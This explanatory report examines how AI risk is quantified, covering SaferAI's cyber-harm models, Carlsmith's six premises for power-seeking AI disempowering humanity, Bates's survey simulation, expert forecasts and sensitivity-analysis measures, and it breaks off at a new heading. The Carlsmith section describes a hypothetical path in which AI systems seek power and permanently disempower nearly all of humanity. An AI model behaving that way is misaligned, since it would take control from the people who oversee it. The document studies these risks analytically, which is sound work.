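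It also distorts how the factors rank in importance. SaferAI divides the change in risk among the four main factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Because the model multiplies its factors, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its mean with AI to its mean without AI. Suppose AI doubles the mean of one factor, and the only other factor that changes is the one in the invented example. With the baseline range scaled up, the doubled factor gets 88% of the change and the other gets 12%. With the narrower range, the shares are 72% and −28%. From the −28%, a defender would conclude that AI makes attackers worse at something when it actually makes them slightly better at it.

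### The tail and the sources of uncertainty

SaferAI compared the tails of the human and LLM results by subtracting each distribution's median and dividing by its interquartile range, which leaves only differences in shape. The human distribution's tail grew heavier with each increase in AI capability, which fits the experts' view that the effects of future systems are harder to judge. The LLM distributions didn't follow this pattern, and their tail was lightest for state-of-the-art AI.

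The difference also appears in dollars, in the LLM estimators' estimates of yearly damage from ransomware attacks on small companies. Their 90% range runs from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion with state-of-the-art AI, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that saturates the benchmarks. The upper end is 199 times the lower end in the first range and 96 times in the second, so the estimates were proportionally less uncertain for an AI system that didn't yet exist than for one the estimators could have read about.

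The heavier human tail doesn't prove that the individual experts were well calibrated. The distribution combines nine people's views, and their best guesses for quantities spread further apart as the tasks got harder. That disagreement alone could produce a heavier tail, even if every expert's own range was too narrow.

SaferAI also used delta indices, which measure how much the distribution of total risk changes once the value of one factor is known. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. But this analysis treats the probability of success as one factor, although it is the product of many steps, so one step could still matter more than the rest. The indices also take the stated ranges as given, so a factor looks unimportant if an estimator was too sure of it.

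In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be highly confident in the final result of a long chain of estimates, but they believe that using ranges and simulation makes it possible. Their example is 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI system reaches a certain benchmark score. However, the simulation uses the ranges that experts and LLM estimators provide and cannot correct their widths. If those ranges are too narrow, claims made with "90% confidence" will be wrong more than 10% of the time.

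SaferAI describes the cyber results as illustrative and recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions, though it thinks they can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. Such comparisons are reasonable when the ranges have similar flaws. They fail in the two scenarios where AI lowered the estimated risk, because even the direction of the change is in doubt.

The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond, which would overstate the damage. But they leave out entirely new kinds of attack, count only economic harm and don't model the fat tail of damage per attack separately, all of which would understate it.

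### Whether the saturated case is still hypothetical

AI systems have become much better at hacking since October 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026, compared with the institute's November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Two systems the institute tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

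These trends can be used to estimate roughly when AI would reach SaferAI's saturated level on Cybench. The hardest Cybench task in the models took the fastest human team at least five and a half hours, about three doublings above the 43-minute task that corresponds to the state-of-the-art level. Starting from October 2025, three doublings take until about December 2026 at the faster rate and until autumn 2027 at the slower one. Since newer systems have beaten the faster trend, AI has probably already reached the saturated level. The dates are approximate because the institute measures task length differently from Cybench. The calculation can't be repeated for BountyBench, because it has no comparable solving times and the best score on it in SaferAI's study was only 12.5%.

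Evaluators more generally are having trouble keeping up with AI cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the newest systems were starting to exceed the limits of the institute's cyber tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described new benchmarks from several companies, including one from the testing lab Irregular that covers gaining administrator rights and reaching a restricted network.

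The scale in SaferAI's models stops at the hardest benchmark task, so the models give the same estimate for every system that can solve all the tasks, even if some are stronger than others. SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because AI had not yet saturated them. When it does, the models will need harder tests and new estimates to go with them.

Even now that such systems have arrived, the saturated estimates are hard to check against what happens. Nobody counts the losses from exactly the attackers and victims in each scenario, and a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion would be hard to contradict. If losses did fall outside it, better defenses or restrictions on access to AI would be as plausible an explanation as a range that was too narrow.

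SaferAI has since begun applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which have far fewer past attacks to build a baseline from. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, which SaferAI researchers co-wrote, still lists elicitation and validation as open questions for the field.

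## The dispute over uncertainty in models of existential catastrophe

Models of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, depend entirely on people's judgments. In 2022 Bates, a health economist, argued that people who multiply such judgments overestimate the risk about tenfold because they ignore how uncertain each one is. The judgments are uncertain, but his lower estimate comes mostly from how he averaged other people's answers.

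### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
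| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

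Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. He called this estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Bates found no published revision of the separate premises, but modest changes would be enough to produce the increase. For example, raising both 40% figures to 57% doubles the product.

### Bates's simulation

Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund put the risk at 15% and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. The contest question assumed that someone had already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises and surveyed 42 readers of online forums that often discuss AI risk. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert.

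| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI, which does what people intend, is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
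| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third step is there because the Future Fund asked only about AI that escapes human control, not about people misusing AI. The averages are geometric means of the odds, which give extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%.

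Bates took his method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's work on the Fermi paradox. They collected published estimates of each factor in the equation for the number of civilizations, then repeatedly picked one estimate per factor at random and multiplied them. Bates did this 5,000 times with his survey answers, so a single run might combine one respondent's answer on incentives with another's on alignment. Because respondents gave single probabilities, the uncertainty in each step is the disagreement between them.

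Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. The mean was 9.65%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used as his headline figure, was 1.6%.

Results cluster at the low end because a high draw can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the result.

The same pattern appeared when Bates used only the experts' answers, and when he used figures from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report, adjusted to fit the Future Fund's question. In both versions, 35% to 40% of the results were below 3%. Merging steps that might overlap made extremely low results rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. To check the method, Bates also varied Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1%, and the skew disappeared, as it should.

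A few extreme answers mattered much more. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates acknowledged that, after this change, answers still differed by a factor of ten only on the step about disempowering humanity.

He also compared the simulated results below 3% with those above 35%. The two groups differed most on whether anyone would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task and on whether AGI could go on to disempower humanity. He concluded that research on containing a misaligned system would do the most to show whether the risk is high or low.

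### What follows from the spread

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, suppose a simpler chain in which a catastrophe takes six independent steps. In one version each step has a 60% chance of happening, and in the other each step's chance is equally likely to be 30% or 90%.

| Feature of the result | Each step 60% | Each step 30% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Median | 4.7% | 2.0% |
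| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Share of results below 3% | 0 | 66% |
| Share of results above 15% | 0 | 11% |

Uncertainty makes low results common, as Bates found, but it also produces some very high ones. The high results keep the mean at 4.7%, because the steps are independent and each still averages 60%.

For a one-time event, the mean is the probability to act on. One of Bates's readers showed this with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and both are equally likely. The probability of two heads is either 1% or 49%, and a gambler who doesn't know which should use the mean, 25%. A bet that wins $80 on two heads and otherwise loses $20 gains $5 on average. A gambler who used the geometric mean of the odds would put the probability at 9% and turn the bet down.

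Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimated the chance that the galaxy is empty. That chance depends on the low end of the distribution for the number of civilizations, so widening the input distributions changes the answer. In Carlsmith's model, by contrast, each simulated result is already a probability of catastrophe, so the mean of the results is the overall probability.

Bates's own survey shows how much depends on the average. He worked out several of these figures in reply to readers:

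| How to combine the survey answers | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix respondents at random, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Bates compared 18.7%, the product of the average probabilities for each step, with 1.6%, the average of the products from his simulation. Both averages were geometric means. With arithmetic means, the figures are 9.7% and 9.65%, so simulating the uncertainty changes almost nothing. The geometric mean raises the first figure because most respondents thought most of the steps likely, and near-certain answers pull the average for each step up. It lowers the second because most of the products are low, and near-zero results pull their average down. The choice of mean also decided whether the simulated estimate fell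 below the Future Fund's 3% mark.

Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, which has a good record for pooling forecasts, and that his main point was the distribution, which readers agreed can matter. He gave the example of a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If the risk is really either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician wired the house, the owner should find out which one did before buying expensive insurance. Similarly, he thought governments should accept large economic costs to control AI if the risk is high, but if the risk is low, they should prepare for it much as they do for natural pandemics.

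This argument works only if the spread corresponds to something people could find out. Another reader pointed out that a 10% risk can equally be split into an even chance of 1% or 19%, or into a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. The survey doesn't show which split is useful. A respondent who is sure that a step depends on a fair coin and one who thinks its probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99% would both answer 50%. The share of Bates's results below 3%, which he described as the chance of living in a "low-risk world", therefore reflects only respondents' opinions and how he combined them.

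### Mixing the respondents

Even with ordinary means, mixing respondents at random lowers the estimate from 17.3% to about 9.7%, because some people are optimistic or pessimistic about several steps at once.

One reader imagined an expert who gives each of the six steps 10% and another who gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If a simulation picks one of the two experts at random for each step, the mean is only 2.6%, because nearly every run includes some of the lower expert's answers. Taking the geometric mean of the two experts' overall odds gives 0.4%. Bates mixed experts' answers across steps and also used the geometric mean of odds, and each choice lowers the estimate.

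In his survey, ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one step a probability below 10%, and five of them did so for two or more steps. The ten respondents gave 19 such answers in all. Under random mixing, at least 37% of the simulated forecasts include one or more of these answers, although only 24% of the respondents gave them.

Bates called dependence the most important limitation of his essay. He defended assuming independence with a table of correlations between the answers. The correlations were mostly modest and concentrated in the question about alignment. A critic objected that he should have correlated the logarithms of the answers, since the model multiplies them. Bates later estimated that dependence might be cutting his result by about half, which he thought tolerable when the answers differ by factors of ten. That is a fair defense of his general picture, but a correction of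 that size matters to anyone who uses the result itself.

### Missing routes and long chains

Several critics rejected the structure of the model. One argued that two of its steps aren't necessary. People might build powerful AI out of curiosity or for prestige even without strong incentives, and someone might release a misaligned system even if aligned ones were easy to build. If so, a low probability for either step shouldn't lower the total probability by much. Bates himself noted that the model considers only one AGI, although containing the first wouldn't guarantee that people could contain the next.

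He replied that the critics should publish their own models. He had found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews with different numbers for its inputs, so he had no other structure to test. He agreed that uncertainty about the structure needed separate treatment, and he narrowed his conclusions to one kind of catastrophe. The lack of a published alternative explains why he used Carlsmith's model, but it isn't evidence that the model is complete.

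A more general criticism is that multiplying a long chain of cautious probabilities biases the answer downward. Nate Soares raised this problem, often called the multiple-stage fallacy, in his review of Carlsmith's report. People avoid extreme probabilities because they seem overconfident, and small differences at each step add up to a large one. Six steps at 95% multiply to 74%, but six at 80% multiply to only 26%. People also find it hard to estimate a later step as if all the earlier ones had happened. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite efforts to stop them, humans are probably worse at controlling AI than they now seem. Someone who estimates the next step without making that update lowers the final probability twice for the same reason, humans' apparent ability to control AI.

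The objection applies to any decomposition, including one that lists the steps needed for survival. Someone who lists six things that must go right for humanity to survive, and cautiously gives each 80%, will put the chance of survival at 26%. The reader who pressed this objection against Bates accepted that such a list would probably overestimate the risk just as badly. The effect of uncertainty also reverses. If survival takes six steps that are each 30% or 90% likely, the median risk of catastrophe rises from 95% to 98% instead of falling. The direction of the bias depends on which outcome the modeler treats as requiring every step to happen, so a long chain is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't by itself justify a particular correction.

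Bates's survey allows a partial test, because he also asked for the overall risk directly. Multiplying the group averages for each step gives 18.7%, which he considered close enough to the average direct answer of 23.2% to show that respondents were consistent. But multiplying each respondent's own answers, then averaging the results in the same way as the direct answers, gives 2.3%, a tenth of the direct figure. A few very low answers probably account for much of the gap. The gap may also mean that respondents were too cautious about the steps, too pessimistic about the total, or thinking of routes that the steps leave out.

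### An interactive model of the disagreement

In 2023, Martin, Chrisman and Englander published an interactive version of Carlsmith's model. Users can enter their own probabilities, choose those of particular reviewers, or see how the result varies across reviewers. The median reviewer's estimate is about 9%.

The model represents the disagreement by fitting a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise. It uses the logit-normal, a bell curve for the logarithm of the odds, and then simulates the product of the premises' probabilities. In one version of the result, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%. Martin, Chrisman and Englander call this spread "meta-uncertainty" and treat it as a guide to how far new information might move an estimate. They recommend using the mean for decisions.

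They also reproduced Bates's effect. When they started from Carlsmith's 5% and widened the distributions, the median fell to about 0.75% but the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell because they had fixed each premise's median instead of its mean.

Users of the model can also account for doubts about Carlsmith's structure in another way. They judge how much risk follows from more general considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe or the way humans displaced other species, then decide how much weight to give these considerations relative to the six premises. Participants in a later workshop suggested equal weights. The weight at least quantifies distrust of the detailed argument, but it is another judgment that nobody can check.

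Martin, Chrisman and Englander draw the probability of each premise independently, as Bates does, though they accept that the real correlations are probably not zero. Their curve therefore describes imaginary experts assembled from different reviewers' answers, and it may understate how many real experts give consistently low or consistently high probabilities across the premises.

### Newer estimates

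More recent surveys ask many more people, usually without splitting the catastrophe into steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran in May and June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The median experts' answers were:

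| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel's risk estimates for the two scenarios differ by a factor of five by 2100 and by a factor of more than twelve by 2030. The difference for 2100, which comes from the assumed pace of AI progress, is nearly as large as the one between superforecasters (about 2%) and AI experts (12%) in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A risk model should treat the pace of progress as a shared parent variable because it affects many of the other inputs.

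A much larger set of numbers comes from a Delphi study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. With no new measures against AI risk, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows four of the highest:

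| Risk | No new measures (95% interval) | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

These figures are far higher than the panel's 0.08% to 1% for 2030, mainly because they describe much smaller disasters. The panel's threshold, killing 10% of humanity, means about 800 million deaths. The MIT study also counts intangible harms, such as the global collapse of democracy. It reports means, which a few high answers can raise, while the panel reports medians.

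Different definitions may not fully explain the difference between the estimates. The panel also forecast an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about 15% by 2031, which is only a rough estimate. This is lower than the MIT figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though an event that killed 50 people would count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated than practiced forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

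Combining the 24 risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they didn't ask for the joint probability. Without assumptions about dependence, their averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

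### Precise averages and divided experts

The MIT study's interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the range that experts think contains the true risk. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so an interval this wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of between 14 and 31 percentage points. Asking four times as many experts would halve the interval, even if no one knew any more about AI. A modeler who used the interval as the range for an input would make that input's distribution too narrow, even if every expert had answered carefully.

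Saeri and colleagues found that experts' typical estimates of harm were similar, but that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Averaging across the panel therefore hides more disagreement about the exceedance probability of a very large harm than about any other output.

Single probabilities can also look more precise than they are. It would take hundreds of comparable cases to tell a forecast of 0.08% from one of 0.8%, and there are none. The gaps between groups are a better indication of how little anyone knows. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people concerned about AI and people skeptical of the danger. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, a factor of more than 160. Discussion didn't move either group much. With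 equal weights, the mean of the two medians is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds is 1.7%, almost the same choice as in Bates's survey.

Some of that gap comes from the deadline and the definition of catastrophe. When the same groups considered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including major population decline and very low well-being, their medians were 40% and 30%.

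## How to find the inputs that dominate the uncertainty

A risk model can have dozens of uncertain inputs, and analysts only have time to study a few closely. To choose, they use importance measures, which quantify how much each input contributes to the result or to its uncertainty. Measures of the contribution to uncertainty depend on the ranges the experts stated. If an overconfident expert states too narrow a range for an input, that input looks unimportant, and the analyst may never check it.

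### Seven measures on one small model

Suppose a cyberattack succeeds if a group gets into a network, has working malware and evades detection. The group can either write the malware or buy it. Each probability is equally likely to be at its low or its high value:

| Step | Low | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Write malware | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Buy malware | 1% | 3% | 2% |
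| Evade detection | 15% | 45% | 30% |

The chance of success is

get in × evade × [1 − (1 − write)(1 − buy)]

which is 2.1% at the means. Seven common measures give these results:

| Measure | Meaning | Get in | Write | Buy | Evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado swing | Change in risk from the input's low to its high value, in percentage points | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Birnbaum | Risk if the step is certain minus risk if it is impossible | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
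| Fussell–Vesely | Share of the risk that involves the step | 100% | 85% | 17% | 100% |
| Risk achievement worth | How many times higher the risk is if the step is certain | 1.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Sobol, first-order | Share of variance from the input alone | 5% | 34% | 1% | 49% |
| Sobol, total | The same, plus all its interactions | 8% | 43% | 1% | 59% |
| Shapley | Share of variance, with interactions split equally | 7% | 38% | 1% | 54% |

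Buying malware ranks last on five of the measures, but it ties for first on risk achievement worth and is a close second on the Birnbaum measure. The rankings differ because the measures quantify different things. If malware became easy to buy, the risk would rise more than eightfold, but the experts are fairly sure that it is hard to buy.

The tornado swing is the simplest measure. An analyst moves one input from its low to its high value, keeps the others at their central values and records the change in the result. A chart of these changes, with the longest bar on top, looks like a tornado. The chart is quick to make and easy to explain, but it never shows the combined effect of several high inputs. The highest risk on this chart would be 3.2%, while the risk with all four inputs at their high values is 5.5%.

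### Measures from reactor safety

Reactor analysts use Birnbaum, Fussell–Vesely and risk achievement worth to decide which equipment deserves the most attention. If F is the risk with every input at its mean, F(1) is the risk when an event is certain and F(0) is the risk when it is impossible, then

- Birnbaum importance = F(1) − F(0)
- risk achievement worth = F(1) / F
- risk reduction worth = F / F(0)

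Fussell–Vesely importance is the risk from all combinations of events that include the given event, divided by F. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) introduced risk reduction worth to help find the improvements that would reduce risk most, and risk achievement worth to help find the equipment that operators most need to keep reliable.

These measures are less useful for a chain of attack steps. Every step is necessary, so each has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 100%. A step's risk achievement worth is 1 divided by its probability, as *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2012) shows for systems that fail only if every component fails. The least likely step therefore always ranks first by risk achievement worth, even if there is no uncertainty about its probability.

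The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also warns in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that a group of components can matter even if no single one does, and that leaving fires or human error out of a model distorts the importance of everything else. It calls the cutoffs somewhat arbitrary. For example, some applications put a component in the top category if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.1, which would include all four steps in the small model.

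The three reactor measures don't depend on the width of the ranges if the inputs are independent and their central values are means. If the range for writing malware should have been 1% to 19% instead of 5% to 15%, its Birnbaum, Fussell–Vesely and risk achievement figures would stay the same. Overprecision doesn't distort the measures in that case, but they also can't show which inputs the uncertainty comes from.

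Uncertainty in the inputs can still make rankings of events by importance unreliable. Borgonovo and Smith calculated risk achievement worth many times for a model of NASA lunar missions, drawing new input values each time. The results for different events overlapped so much that an analyst could not confidently tell the important events from the unimportant ones.

The NRC's risk software has another measure that does include width. The NRC's *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* defines it as

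uncertainty importance = Birnbaum importance × standard deviation of the input

An expert who halves an input's standard deviation therefore halves its importance. In the small model, evading detection scores 0.011 and writing malware scores 0.009. With the wider range of 1% to 19%, writing malware scores 0.016 and ranks first.

### Variance and Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the result. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, give the two main ones for an input Xₖ and a result Y:

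- first-order: Sₖ = Var(E[Y | Xₖ]) / Var(Y)
- total: Tₖ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xₖ)] / Var(Y)

An input's first-order index is the share of the output variance an analyst could expect to remove by learning that input exactly. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every other input exactly. A large gap between the two means the input matters mostly in combination with others. The usual method needs (p + 2) × N runs of the model for p inputs and N samples, so ten inputs and 10,000 samples require 120,000 runs. These take little computing time if the model only multiplies numbers.

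In models that multiply wide distributions, interactions account for much of the variance. In the four-factor example (number of attackers, attempts, chance of success and harm, each with σ = 0.668), each factor has a first-order index of 11% and a total index of 43%. The first-order indices add up to only 45%, and the remaining 55% comes from factors being high or low together.

Analysts can avoid this by taking the logarithm of the result, which turns the product into a sum. The interactions then disappear, and each factor accounts for 25% of the variance. But the variance of the logarithm gives as much weight to the difference between $1,000 and $10,000 of damage as to the difference between $1 billion and $10 billion, so it suits questions about orders of magnitude better than questions about expected losses.

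Variance is also a poor summary of a result with a heavy tail, because a few extreme values can dominate it. For one version of the model in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024), the variance-based Sobol index rates wind as far more important than humidity. Two measures that compare whole distributions rank humidity first, and a third rates wind as only moderately more important.

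### Borgonovo's delta and Shapley values

Borgonovo's delta is the best known of the measures that compare whole distributions. The analyst fixes an input at one value, finds the new distribution of the result and measures how far it is from the original. Delta is the average over all values of the input:

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the result and f(y | Xᵢ) is its density once the input is known. Delta can't exceed 1 and is zero if the input has no effect on the result. According to *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024), delta doesn't change if the analyst replaces the result with its logarithm, so they don't have to choose between dollars and orders of magnitude.

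Deltas don't add up to 100%, so they can't be read as shares of a total. They are also harder to estimate than variances. For one test model, *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) found that Borgonovo's original method mostly gave larger estimates than its own. Delta depends very little on the tail. If learning an input doubled the chance of the worst 1% of outcomes, that would add only about 0.01 to the distance between the two distributions.

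Shapley values give shares that always add up to 100%. Imagine that an analyst learns the inputs one by one, in a random order. An input's Shapley value is the average amount of variance that it explains at the moment the analyst learns it. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show that this value is never negative and that, for independent inputs, it lies between the first-order and total Sobol indices. (The Shapley values in SaferAI's cyber models can be negative because they divide up a change in average risk, not a variance.)

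Shapley values also work for correlated inputs, for which the Sobol division of variance fails. But they can credit an input with variance it doesn't cause. If the result depends only on input A, and input B has a correlation of 0.5 with A, Owen and Prieur's formula for normally distributed inputs gives B 12.5% of the variance. That is reasonable for deciding what to measure, since B contains information about A, but misleading for deciding what to change, because changing B wouldn't affect the result.

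### How a narrow range hides an important input

In the model with four equal factors, every measure of uncertainty gives a four-way tie. Suppose, however, that the expert on harm was badly overprecise and the true σ is 2.0 instead of 0.668. The 90% range should then have run from 1/27 of the median to 27 times the median, and the stated range contains the truth only 42% of the time. Harm's share of the log-variance is

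2.0² / (2.0² + 3 × 0.668²) = 4.0 / 5.34 = 75%

The other measures change too:

| Measure | Each factor, as stated | Harm, with its true width | Each other factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of log-variance | 25% | 75% | 8% |
| Sobol, first-order | 11% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Sobol, total | 43% | 99% | 36% |
| Shapley share of variance | 25% | 57% | 14% |
| Delta | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

An analyst with the stated ranges would have no reason to study harm first, even though it matters far more than the other three factors. A more sophisticated measure doesn't help, because all of them use the same distributions. Harm's stated σ is a third of the true one, and variance is the square of σ, so harm's stated contribution to the log-variance is a ninth of what it should be.

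Overprecision distorts the ranking much less when it is equal across inputs. If every σ is too small by the same factor, each input's share of the log-variance stays the same. The ranking goes wrong when some experts are more overprecise than others, as Cooke's panels and Lin and Bier's analysis give reason to expect.

The extreme case is an input that the modeler enters as a fixed number. Its stated variance is zero, so it scores zero on every measure of uncertainty importance, however little anyone knows about it.

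### Importance for the tail

People who worry about catastrophes care more about what makes harm enormous than about what makes it vary. A simple way to identify the inputs responsible is to compare the simulation runs in which harm exceeds a threshold with the other runs. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (Raguet and Marrel, 2018) traces this method to Spear and Hornberger's 1980 work on environmental models. For each input, they measured the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the two groups of runs.

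Analysts can also replace the result with 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, then calculate the usual indices. Raguet and Marrel call this target analysis. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) does the same with Shapley values.

Ranking inputs by their effect on the tail can reverse their ranking by variance. Suppose that attackers, attempts and success still have σ = 0.668, but harm per attack is a fixed amount except for a 0.5% chance that the attack spreads and does 1,000 times as much damage. Harm accounts for only 15% of the log-variance, compared with 28% for each of the other factors. But the attack has spread in more than 99% of the runs where total damage exceeds 100 times its usual median, and harm's first-order index for crossing that threshold is 97%.

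Raguet and Marrel distinguish target analysis from conditional analysis, which uses only the runs beyond the threshold to find what makes some worse than others. In this example the attack has spread in nearly all of those runs, so spreading explains almost none of the differences between them, and the other three factors explain the rest. Defenders should therefore focus on stopping attacks from spreading if they want to prevent catastrophes, and on the other three factors if they want to limit the damage once an attack has spread.

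Tail measures are just as vulnerable to narrow ranges. Even a perfectly calibrated expert who gives only a 5th and a 95th percentile for harm cannot report a 0.5% chance of something far worse. A bounded distribution fitted to her answers would omit that possibility.

Compression also changes what a typical catastrophe looks like. In the model with four equal factors, when total harm is 100 times its median, each factor is typically about 3 times its own median, so the catastrophe seems to come from everything going moderately wrong at once. If the true σ of harm per attack is 2.0, then for the same total, harm per attack is typically about 32 times its median and the other factors are only 1.5 times theirs.

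These measures need many runs because few runs reach the tail. With the four narrow ranges, only about 3 in 10,000 runs exceed 100 times the median, which is too few for any comparison. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) uses importance sampling, which draws extreme cases more often and then gives them less weight to correct for the oversampling.

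### Testing whether a ranking holds

The ranking of inputs depends on the widths of their distributions, which may be wrong, so analysts can vary the widths and check whether the ranking changes. If experts' 90% ranges contain the truth only 50% of the time, the true σ is 2.44 times the stated one. An analyst can therefore multiply each input's σ by 2.44 in turn, keeping its median fixed, and recalculate each input's share of the uncertainty.

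Suppose one factor has a range that extends a factor of 10 on either side of its median and three others have ranges that extend a factor of 3. The widest factor has 59% of the log-variance and the others have about 14% each. If the σ of one of the three narrower factors should be 2.44 times its stated value, correcting it raises that factor's share to 48% and lowers the first factor's to 36%. For a product of lognormal factors, the factor with the largest share keeps that position in this test only if its stated σ is more than 2.44 times that of every other factor.

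Widening all the inputs together leaves their shares of the log-variance unchanged but may change the decision. Suppose a developer will release a system only if the chance of harm exceeding 100 times the median is below 1%. In the four-factor example, widening any one factor raises that chance from 0.03% to 1.1%, already above the limit, and widening all four raises it to 7.9%. The decision therefore depends on every expert's range being about right, which ranking the inputs would not reveal.

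Hart and Gremaud developed a more systematic test, which searches for the change in the input distributions that most alters a Sobol index. It reweights the existing runs instead of requiring new ones. They tried it on a model of a spreading pollutant with nine inputs, each known to within 30%. The strength of the source ranked first under the original distributions but fifth after one such change.

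Hart and Gremaud's method moves probability within each stated range but never outside it, so it can't detect that a range is too narrow unless the analyst starts with a deliberately wide one. They suggest doing this, with most of the probability near the best estimate.

### Value of information

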